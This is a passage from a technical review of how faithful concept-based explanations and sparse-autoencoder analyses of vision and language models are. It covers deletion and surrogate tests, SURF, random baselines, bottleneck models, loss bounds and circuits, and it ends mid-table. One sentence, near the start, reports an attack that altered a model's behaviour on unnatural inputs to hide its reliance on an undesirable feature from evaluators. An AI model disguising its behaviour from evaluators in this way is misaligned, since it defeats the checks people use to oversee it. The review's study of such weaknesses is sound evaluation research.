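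Each deletion needs a baseline, a value that stands for the concept's absence. Zero is the usual choice, but Kumar and Ahuja point out that it may not remove the concept cleanly. Suppose a "bed" feature has a strength of about 5 in photographs with a bed and 2 in photographs without one, and its weight for bedroom is 1. Setting the strength from 5 to 0 lowers the bedroom logit by 5, but the presence of a bed accounts for a difference of only 3. Gray paint has similar problems, because the model may still detect a bed from the shape of the gray patch, and the patch may also cover the pillow. Averaging the output over the values that a feature could naturally take is more accurate but takes a lot of computation.

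Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, and a highly nonlinear model can behave unpredictably on them. A fall in accuracy may then reflect the strange input rather than the missing concept. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploits this, in which researchers changed a model's behavior only on unnatural inputs, to hide that it relied on an undesirable feature for natural ones.

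Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests for these reasons. Their argument is strongest for deletions in the image or at early layers. If the model's head is linear, removing a concept from the last layer's activations changes each logit by exactly that concept's contribution, so only the baseline problem remains.

Even a well-designed deletion test mainly checks the order of the concepts. An explanation that assigns 90 percent of the logit to "bed" and 10 percent to "pillow" gets the same score as one that assigns them 51 and 49 percent. A good score shows that the top concepts affect the predicted class, but not how much of the full prediction they account for. The deletion scores of FACE and LAD have the same limit.

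### Surrogate tests

A surrogate test computes an output from the explanation, without changing the input, and compares it with the model's output. The error can be low because of the surrogate rather than the explanation. In an extreme case, if the explanation were a serial number for each image and the surrogate were a table listing the model's output for each number, the error would be zero, but a reader would learn nothing from the explanation.

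Real surrogates can have a milder form of this problem. ICE's test rebuilds the activation and runs the head on it, and the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues requires training a neural network to do the rebuilding. A reader who sees only a list of concepts can't do either of these things.

Both tests also ignore part of the explanation. These methods usually give each concept a strength in the image and an importance for each class. Rebuilding the activation requires only the strengths, so the importances could be completely wrong without affecting the score. Kumar and Ahuja therefore require that the surrogate be as simple as possible and use every part of the explanation, and that the comparison cover all the outputs.

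In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues replace the formula with an automated simulator that tries to predict the model's output from the explanation. This also tests how well the explanation communicates its concepts, which a formula can't do. But a capable simulator may guess some outputs from its own knowledge, so its score means little unless it is compared with its score without an explanation.

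### SURF and the test with random explanations

Kumar and Ahuja presented SURF at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. Its surrogate multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds up the results:

ŷᵢ = aᵢ₁zᵢ₁ + aᵢ₂zᵢ₂ + aᵢ₃zᵢ₃ + …

Here ŷᵢ is the surrogate's logit for class i, zᵢₖ is the strength of that class's concept k in the image, and aᵢₖ is the concept's importance. The surrogate has no parameters to train. SURF then measures two errors, averaged over images:

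logit error = average over classes of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

probability error = ½ · Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

where yᵢ and pᵢ are the model's logit and probability for class i, and p̂ᵢ is the surrogate's probability. The probability error is the share of probability that one would have to move between classes to make the two predictions match. In the earlier bedroom example, where the surrogate returned logits of 4, 1 and 3.9 instead of 4, 3 and 1, the logit error is (0 + 2 + 2.9)/3, or about 1.6, and the probability error is about 0.43.

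The true faithfulness of a real explanation is unknown, so Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF on three artificial explanations whose order of faithfulness is clear in advance. All three explain a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 kinds of object. The perfect explanation takes its directions and importances from the weights of the model's last layer. The partly random one, which is the extreme case from the first section, has random importances, and the fully random one has random directions too. A good score should get worse from each explanation to the next. The table gives the share of images for which the explanation and the model have the same top class, followed by the probability error.

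| Test | Perfect | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 100%, 0 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |
| ICE's surrogate | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| Trained surrogate | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

Only SURF passed the test. ICE's surrogate gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score because it never uses the importances. The trained surrogate scored the fully random explanation far above the perfect one. When Kumar and Ahuja trained it with a different loss, it matched the model's top class only about 6 percent of the time for all three explanations, so its scores didn't distinguish them.

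The trained surrogate's results also show that softmax can mask large errors in the logits. For the fully random explanation, its probability error was only 0.125, but its logits were off by 168 on average.

SURF's design helps it pass this check. Its surrogate has the same form as the model's last layer, so it always gives the perfect explanation an error of zero. The partly random explanation tests whether a score uses importances, and only SURF's surrogate does. The check therefore shows that SURF can detect bad importances and bad directions, but not that it ranks realistic explanations correctly.

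### Seven methods with five concepts

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods, giving each five concepts per output. ConceptSHAP is the method of Yeh and colleagues, and HU-MCD is the follow-up to MCD by Grobrügge and colleagues. CDISCO finds directions with a matrix decomposition and their importance from gradients. These are the results for the object classifier:

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
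|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

Four methods matched the model's top class about 99 percent of the time, but their probability errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.628. The SAE had the lowest error and still put nearly a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes.

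The methods did not all have the same capacity. The SAE had 505 features shared across all classes, with five active at a time. Each MCD or HU-MCD concept is a subspace with many directions, so five concepts can carry much more information than five SAE features, which are single directions.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest two reasons for the large errors. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts for "kitchen" may have meaningless strengths in a photograph of a bedroom. Most also don't require the concepts to add up to the logit. Those that do, such as MCD, reach the total by including a remainder that a person can't interpret and that SURF leaves out.

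The SAE was not the best on every task. On a model that predicts attributes of celebrity faces, MCD matched 96.6 percent of the predictions and the SAE matched 81.9 percent. On a model that estimates a person's age, the SAE's explanation differed from the model's answer by an average of 3.67 years, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO's. The SAE's gap is still large relative to the model's own average error of 5.14 years.

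Kumar and Ahuja also tested two other object classifiers, VGG11 and InceptionV3. The SAE again had the lowest errors, but its probability error was 0.567 on VGG11 and 0.226 on InceptionV3. It matched VGG11's top class only 62.4 percent of the time, while ICE did so 93.7 percent of the time. A developer who compared only top-class matches would have chosen ICE, despite its logit error of 3.58 against the SAE's 0.47.

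Adding concepts did not reliably improve faithfulness. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off, which gives users a reasonable point to stop adding concepts. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many. Its creators had used a deletion test to claim that it was more faithful, so the choice of test can change which method looks better.

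SURF works only at the final layer, because a weighted sum can't represent the nonlinear computation that follows earlier layers. It also assumes that a reader will treat the importances as weights in a sum, which some methods aren't designed for. CRAFT's importances, for example, come from a sensitivity analysis and need not be on the scale of the logits. If a surrogate returned half of each logit in the bedroom example, every class would keep its rank, but the probability error would be about 0.16.

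Scale can't explain all the errors, because rank correlation ignores scale and ICE's rank correlation was only 0.093. A bad SURF score shows that adding up the listed concepts gives the wrong prediction, but the concepts may still be relevant to the model. Even when a good score shows that the sum is right, people still have to judge whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

### The case for loss measures

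Researchers usually judge SAEs by their reconstruction error, or by the added loss and KL divergence after splicing. Kumar and Ahuja object that none of these numbers is easy to interpret on its own. But they accept that added loss and KL divergence work well for comparing SAEs with one another, which is what they were needed for in the papers that introduced them. If two SAEs at the same layer have the same number of active features and KL divergences of 0.1 and 0.2, the first preserves the model's predictions better. A developer choosing between them doesn't need to know whether 0.1 is low enough for the SAE to explain a prediction.

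This defense is reasonable. Splicing also works at layers where SURF doesn't, and the KL divergence covers the full prediction. But comparing SAEs with each other can't reveal a weakness they all share unless researchers include a competitor they know to be bad.

### Random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions. The SAEs also had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so their settings matched the data.

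When all the true features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE, which picks the strongest features across a batch instead of for each activation, explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as recovered if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Two other types of SAE did about as badly, while an ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

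In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four types of SAE explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the difference in recovery. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real model, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery harder.

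An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the true features, because a large dictionary contains many directions. In two dimensions, twelve directions spaced 30 degrees apart always include one within 15 degrees of any activation. Using that direction alone, the SAE can reconstruct at least 93 percent of the activation's squared length, whatever the true features are.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that they had prevented from learning freely. They made three kinds of baseline:

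- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change.
- The frozen encoder has random weights for deciding which inputs activate a feature.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

In each case, training could still adjust the rest of the SAE. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Concept accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts a property of a text, such as its language, and chance is 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French.

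| SAE | Explained variance | Concept accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored nearly as well as the trained SAE on automated interpretability, where one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict when the feature fires. The predictions were right 88 percent of the time for the soft-frozen SAE and 90 percent for the trained SAE.

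No single baseline matches the fully trained SAEs on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines match, because they use the best baseline for each measure. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at predicting concepts in 21 and at editing in 20. Each version had only three training runs, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

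The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound, because they have plenty of room to learn. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the explained variance to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681, but a direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature.

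The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored 0.491 to 0.509. These scores are all so close to 0.5 that we can learn little about the SAE or the baselines by comparing them.

Even with these reservations, the baselines are useful because they show how much of its score an SAE can get when its learning is restricted. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three alongside any new SAE and comparing them on each measure separately. They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

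The baselines also did fairly well on KL divergence. The soft-frozen decoder came close to fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU type and sometimes beat them. KL divergence can still be a good measure of faithfulness, because a dictionary can preserve the model's output even if its directions are partly random. But a low divergence can't establish that the features are units the model itself uses. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites related evidence from Paulo and Belrose, who found that only about 30 percent of features recurred when they retrained the same SAE with a different random seed.

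Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the SAE. Their SAEs had similar reconstruction and automated interpretability scores on trained and untrained models. The 2026 version of the study, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found this in many settings across a wide range of model sizes. The result supports the warning of Méloux and colleagues about plausible explanations of untrained networks, but it isn't evidence of unfaithful reconstruction, since the SAEs may have reconstructed the untrained models' activations faithfully. The features may look interpretable because the text itself contains patterns.

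### Random concepts in bottleneck models

Accuracy can be misleading in the same way. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studied bottlenecks added to a classifier after training. The original network stays fixed, a new layer turns its activations into concept scores, and a new head predicts the class from those scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only the head. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, random concepts were almost as accurate as an equal number of real ones. Results were similar on a data set of birds and two others.

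This works because random concepts can preserve the activations. Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the concepts are c₁ = h₁ + h₂ and c₂ = h₁ − h₂. If the original head computes a logit of 3h₁ + h₂, the new head can compute the same logit with 2c₁ + c₂. In general, K random concepts are enough for a linear head if the activations vary in at most K dimensions. Real activations often vary mostly in far fewer dimensions than they have entries. As Schmalwasser and colleagues added random concepts, they reconstructed the activations better and the accuracy approached that of the original network.

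The head can therefore use the concept scores as a code for the activations, a problem closely related to leakage. A surrogate test would not reveal this, because the scores and the head's weights reproduce the bottleneck's output exactly. High accuracy shows that the scores contain enough information for the task, but not that the "striped" score is related to stripes.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose checking the concepts directly. They call a concept layer faithful if its scores match the true concepts on the images the model will classify. This does not test whether an explanation reproduces the model's output. They suggest three measures, depending on where the concept labels come from.

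If the labels come from another collection of images, the concepts may look different there. The first measure, domain divergence, tests this by training a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart from their activations:

divergence ≈ 2 · (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the classifier's error rate. The divergence is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. It requires no concept labels for the new images. On artificial images of colored and textured shapes, its correlation with the loss of concept accuracy between collections was above 0.9. The classifier might also pick up on differences that don't affect the concepts, so a high divergence is a warning and not proof of a problem.

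If a vision-language model supplies the labels, the second measure is their accuracy, and the third is the correlation between the labeling errors and the activations. Training largely averages out random errors but not systematic ones. If the labeling model labels a boat in every image that contains water, the bottleneck will learn to detect water and call it a boat. Measuring either the accuracy or the correlation requires true concept labels for at least a sample of images, and people often choose these bottlenecks because they have no such labels.

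Schmalwasser and colleagues trained bottlenecks to identify 36 kinds of object in the artificial images. To reveal concept errors that accuracy hides, they then replaced the learned head with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, because that rule can't compensate for bad concepts.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with learned head | Accuracy with correct rule |
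|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Same kind of image, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned head was almost perfect in every case, even when the correct rule did little better than chance (about 3 percent). The row with random errors supports the claim that unsystematic mistakes matter much less.

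The proposed measures can also mislead. Of the three vision-language models, Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation between errors and activations (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer it by this criterion. Its concepts were also the most accurate, yet they were nearly useless with the correct rule, probably because Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from an image of a single object, so a bottleneck that rarely detects any can be right about most of them and still fail to identify the object.

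## When a partial explanation can be trusted

An explanation that accounts for only part of a prediction can still support a conclusion, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on the missing part.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

If an explanation of a "bedroom" prediction lists a bed and a pillow, a reader could draw several conclusions, each requiring different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
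|---|---|---|
| The bed matters somewhat | Removing it changes the output | An ablation that changes the output more than removing comparable features does |
| The bed and pillow are sufficient | The model still predicts "bedroom" from these two | Erasing everything else leaves the prediction the same |
| The bed is necessary | The model would not predict "bedroom" without it | Erasing only the bed changes the prediction |
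| The bed and pillow are all that matters | Nothing else affects the output | A limit on the effect of every other feature and of the remainder |

A high feature strength isn't enough for any of these claims, since the model may not use the feature.

A concept can also be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. The classifier from earlier outputs "vehicle" if it detects wheels or headlights, so in a photograph with both, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary. An explanation that lists only the wheels is correct about what suffices, but a reader who takes it as complete will wrongly expect covering the wheels to change the prediction. A low SURF error is some evidence that a list is complete, but only for the inputs tested.

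### The smallest sets of concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for sets of concepts that are sufficient or necessary for a model's prediction. The search starts from a fixed list of concepts and the class that the model predicts for an image.

- A set is sufficient if the model predicts the same class whichever of the other concepts one erases. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no superfluous concepts, so it stops being sufficient if one removes any of them.
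- A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the predicted class, again with no superfluous concepts.

In the photograph with wheels and headlights, {wheels} and {headlights} are both abductive explanations, and {wheels, headlights} is the only contrastive one. An abductive explanation always shares at least one concept with every contrastive explanation. If they had none in common, erasing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set in place, and because that set is sufficient for the prediction, the prediction could not change.

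Checking directly whether a set of concepts is sufficient is impractical because it requires testing the model with every combination of the other concepts erased. For a set of two concepts from a list of 300, there are 2²⁹⁸ combinations. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the model is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, a single run with all the other concepts erased is enough to check whether the set is sufficient.

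A single run on a few concepts can show that they are sufficient for the prediction only if adding other concepts would not change it. There is reported evidence for this assumption, but it can fail when a concept counts against the predicted class. Suppose a bed adds 4 to the bedroom score, a pillow adds 3, and a sink adds 5 to the kitchen score. The model predicts "bedroom" from all three (7 against 5) and from the bed alone (4 against 0). The run on the bed alone would make the bed look sufficient, but the model predicts "kitchen" from the bed and the sink without the pillow (5 against 4).

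One search algorithm uses the overlap between the two kinds of explanation by proposing a set that shares a concept with every contrastive explanation found so far. If the set is sufficient, the algorithm drops concepts until dropping any other would make it insufficient, which gives an abductive explanation. If the set isn't sufficient, erasing all the concepts outside it changes the prediction, so the algorithm shrinks the group of erased concepts to a contrastive explanation. A simpler algorithm tries every set of one or two concepts, and another checks whether explanations from one image also work for others. "Smallest" means only that no concept in the set is unnecessary, so an image can have many smallest sets of different sizes.

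Canizales and colleagues tested the search on five image classifiers. An image could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but a few explanations covered most images. In each of the four groups of images they describe in most detail, such as correctly labeled cars, at least one method of erasing concepts gave five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones. When the researchers mixed groups, each explanation covered a much smaller share of the images, so the explanations didn't fit just any image.

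### How the choice of erasure changes the answer

These results depend on the erasure method. Canizales and colleagues compared three. Their own, orthogonal erasure, removes the part of the activation that lies along the erased concepts, keeps the strength of the other concepts, and leaves everything outside the concept list unchanged. SPLiCE first rewrites the activation as a sum of a few concepts and then drops the unwanted ones, so whatever those few concepts don't capture is lost before the test begins. LEACE is the linear erasure method that Naowarat and colleagues used to remove gender from BERT's representations.

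For correctly labeled cars, the search found an average of 1,602 contrastive explanations per image with orthogonal erasure, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SPLiCE. For misclassified trucks, the averages were 46, 52 and 26, respectively. The searches had time limits, so some of these differences may reflect how fast the search ran with each method. With LEACE, it was so slow that it found no abductive explanations for either group.

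Whether a set of concepts is sufficient can depend on whether the test keeps the remainder. In the earlier car and truck example, the activation was (3, 4, 2), with "wheel" on the first axis, "sky" on the second and no feature on the third. Erasing both concepts orthogonally leaves (0, 0, 2), which scores 2 for car and 8 for truck. The model still predicts "truck", so the smallest sufficient set is empty. Rebuilding the activation from the concepts instead gives (3, 4, 0), and the model predicts "car", so even the full list of concepts is insufficient.

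Canizales and colleagues stopped using SPLiCE for VGG19, an image classifier, because its reconstruction changed the prediction too often before they had erased anything. For every model, they also excluded images where the full list of concepts did not preserve the prediction, so their coverage figures apply only to the remaining images.

A sufficient set found with orthogonal erasure consists of the named concepts plus whatever the concept list doesn't cover. Both kinds of explanation also concern only the winning class, not the full prediction.

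Some of the sets contained absurd concepts. When CLIP labeled satellite images as "annual crop", two of the five most common explanations were "fairy" and "coal". CLIP may depend on something strange in these images, or the direction for "fairy" may overlap with one that CLIP uses for crops. Erasing the direction changes the output in either case, so someone still has to check what the direction detects.

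### A bound on the model's loss

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a mathematical guarantee for language models from splicing. The paper measures loss in bits, so one extra bit halves the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token.

To limit how large the loss can get, they first mix the model's probabilities equally with a uniform guess over all V tokens:

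smoothed p = ½ · p + ½ · (1/V)

Any two losses can then differ by at most Δ = log₂(V + 1), which is about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

The derivation has two steps. On any text, the original model's loss is at most the spliced model's loss plus the absolute difference between them. Averaging over texts gives

L_model ≤ L_spliced + gap

The second step deals with features that are missing from a sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run the SAE on a calibration set of 2.24 million tokens and list every feature that is active at least once. They then consider a restricted model that may use only these features. On a new text that needs no other features, the restricted and spliced models are identical. On any other text, their losses differ by at most Δ. If a share η of texts needs an unseen feature, then L_spliced ≤ L_restricted + Δη, and together

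L_model ≤ L_restricted + gap + Δη

Researchers estimate the three terms from test texts and add a margin for sampling error. With 10,000 texts, a margin of about 0.75 bits for Llama makes the bound hold with 95 percent confidence. The table gives the bounds in bits for one layer of each model.

| Model | Layer | Model's own loss | Restricted loss | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
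| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 12 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 17.0 |

A bound is "non-vacuous" if it is below the loss of uniform guessing. All three meet this standard, but it is a very low one. When splicing makes predictions worse, the restricted loss already includes the increase in loss, and the formula adds it again as the gap, so the bound is roughly the model's own loss plus twice the gap. For Llama, the bound could still be non-vacuous with a gap as large as about 5.8 bits, which would reduce the typical probability of the correct token to less than a fiftieth of its original value.

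The results for different layers of Llama show how weak a bound can be and still pass. These figures leave out the sampling margin, so using more test texts could not improve on them. The last column shows how often the spliced and original models ranked the same token first.

| Layer | Restricted loss | Gap | Unseen-feature penalty | Bound | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.15 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
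| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 0.24 | 25.24 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 0.34 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.88 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.34 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 0.21 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.14 | 10.55 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

Layer 20 passes easily, with a bound of 12.52 against 16.97 for guessing, although the spliced model agrees with the original on barely a third of its top tokens. Layers 4 to 16 can't pass with any amount of test data, because their reconstructions were poor to begin with and later layers amplified the errors. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the bounds were similar at all six layers tested. The Llama SAE might do better with its usual settings, since it was designed for 192 active features per token and the test allowed only 64.

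Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that measuring the model's loss directly gives a much tighter bound, about 5.5 bits for Llama. They use the SAE to test whether its features preserve enough of the model's behavior to give any useful bound. The breakdown also shows where a failure comes from. When they used only 0.28 million calibration tokens for Llama, about 25 percent of test texts needed an unseen feature, and the penalty was about 4.2 bits instead of 0.05.

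The penalty assumes that each unseen feature does as much harm as possible, which can be far too pessimistic. When the researchers kept only the features that were active at least 20 times in the calibration set, 41 percent of test texts needed an excluded feature, and the bound rose from 7.9 to 14.8 bits even though the restricted loss hardly changed.

The guarantee concerns the average loss, so it doesn't cover individual predictions. At layer 24 of Llama, the spliced model completed a logic puzzle about a violinist almost exactly as the original did. On a similar puzzle about an enzyme, the original model's top token was the beginning of "insoluble", while the spliced model's was "a". The guarantee also covers only texts like those in the test. The bounds remained non-vacuous when the researchers replaced 15 percent of tokens with random ones, but they were vacuous for completely random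 text.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An explanation that is reliable on familiar inputs can fail on new ones. GlanceNets, concept models that tie each concept to a single factor, are designed to detect and reject such inputs. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) attribute leakage to this shift from familiar to new inputs. They argue that a model's concepts can carry information about other properties that were nearly constant during training. This information has no effect until those properties vary.

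Their main test uses handwritten digits. They trained models only on images of 4s and 5s, with one concept for each digit, and then trained a linear classifier to tell from those two concepts whether each of the other eight digits was odd or even. A 3 is neither a 4 nor a 5, so the concepts should be no help. They measured leakage as

leakage = 2 · |accuracy − ½|

which is zero for random guessing and 100 percent for a perfect classifier. An ordinary bottleneck model had a leakage of about 28 percent, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64 percent.

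A GlanceNet is a VAE with a classifier attached. It learns some of its latent variables from concept labels and uses only these to predict the class, while the others help to rebuild the image. It also learns a prototype, or typical position, for each class. The model rejects an image if its latent values are too far from every prototype or if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. In the digit test, it rejected about 85 percent of the unfamiliar images. Leakage was about 2 percent with the rejection step and about 30 percent without it, so better-aligned concepts did not prevent leakage by themselves.

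In a second test, the models learned from simple shapes that stayed in nearly the same position, and then had to classify shapes by position. Leakage was 80 percent for the bottleneck model, 98 percent for the GlanceNet without rejection, and negligible for the GlanceNet with rejection.

The leakage scores are low partly because Marconato and colleagues gave every rejected image a random label. The concept values for a rejected image may contain as much extra information as before, but the model no longer uses it. Rejection also can't help when leakage occurs on familiar images. The bird models that Saralajew and colleagues studied inferred wing and tail concepts from the head in ordinary bird photographs, of the kind a GlanceNet is designed to accept. The model also rejects some ordinary images, because Marconato and colleagues set the limits to accept 95 percent of training images.

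### The choice of images and the number of concepts

The images used to find or name the concepts, called the probe dataset, can change an explanation even if the model stays the same. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by generating explanations of a classifier for 365 types of scene from two collections of labeled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal.

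With ADE20k, the explanation for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard, but with Pascal it consisted of "plaything" and "road". A method that names individual neurons gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on which of the two datasets it used. It named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained a linear classifier for each of 32 concepts on each collection. Most classifiers detected their concepts well, but the two directions learned for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. One reason may be that the collections differ in how common the concepts are. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images. The researchers recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

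They also questioned explanations that assume the model detects concepts first and infers the scene from them. Many concepts were harder for a model to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. "Toilet", "shower" and "bathtub", for example, were all harder to learn than "bathroom". This makes it less plausible that the model recognizes a bathroom by first finding those objects. It doesn't prove that the model ignores them, since a concept may be hard to learn because the object is small or has few labeled examples.

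An explanation also has to be short enough to use. In a study with 125 people, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants to mark which concepts were present in an image. With 8 concepts, participants found 71.7 percent of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per image. With 32, they found 56.8 percent and took 46 seconds. The researchers then used the participants' answers to calculate an explanation score for each of four classes. The class with the highest score matched the model's prediction 63 to 65 percent of the time, regardless of the number of concepts. Participants who saw only example images for each class chose correctly 60 percent of the time.

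The study's often-cited proposal to limit explanations to 32 concepts is based mainly on participants' preferences. When participants could see how many predictions each explanation got right, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 percent chose 64. They had little experience with machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

### Whether an ablation survives retraining

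Researchers usually compare SAEs trained from different random seeds by checking whether their features point in similar directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asks instead whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its closest match in an SAE trained from another seed. If δ is the change in the model's output from removing the feature, and δ′ the change from removing its match, then

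error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over the test images. An ablation carries over if the error is at most 0.25. A match that has an effect in exactly the same direction but only half as large would just pass.

Li tested sparse autoencoders for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which learns by matching images to text. The tests used different numbers of features and different layers.

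| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that carry over | Features that carry over to all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No ablation carried over to SAEs with random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches, so the successes were not due to a lenient test. But even in the best case, more than 40 percent of features had a different effect in at least one other SAE. A conclusion based on such a feature could depend on which SAE the researcher trained.

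Two features can point the same way and still differ because they fire on different parts of an image. Li gives a formula for the error at the layer where one removes the feature:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ the similarity of their firing patterns, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. With equal strengths (r = 1), nearly identical directions (c = 0.95) and moderately similar firing patterns (ρ = 0.8), the error is 0.48, well over the limit. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that matched well on both the directions they detect and the directions they add still failed.

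One possible explanation is that the second SAE splits the feature into several narrower ones. Li tested this by using a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features to imitate the original. In the best case, this raised the number of successes only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560, so most failures had another cause.

The layer error is about a hundred times faster to calculate than the full test at layer 6, and it gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each row of the table. Li suggests using it to screen features and then running the full test on those that matter. The full test is still necessary because later layers can magnify a small difference. For one pair, the error was 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output.

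### Circuits across examples and tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied whether an explanation of one prediction also describes how the model handles similar ones. The explanations they studied were circuits, which are sets of model parts that together produce a behavior. They used five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 percent of parts with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

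The table gives the measured consistency and specificity for two ways of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP. Consistency is the share of an example's selected parts that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more performance on a task drops when one removes that task's circuit instead of another task's.

| Circuit made of | Consistency | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit |
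|---|---|---|
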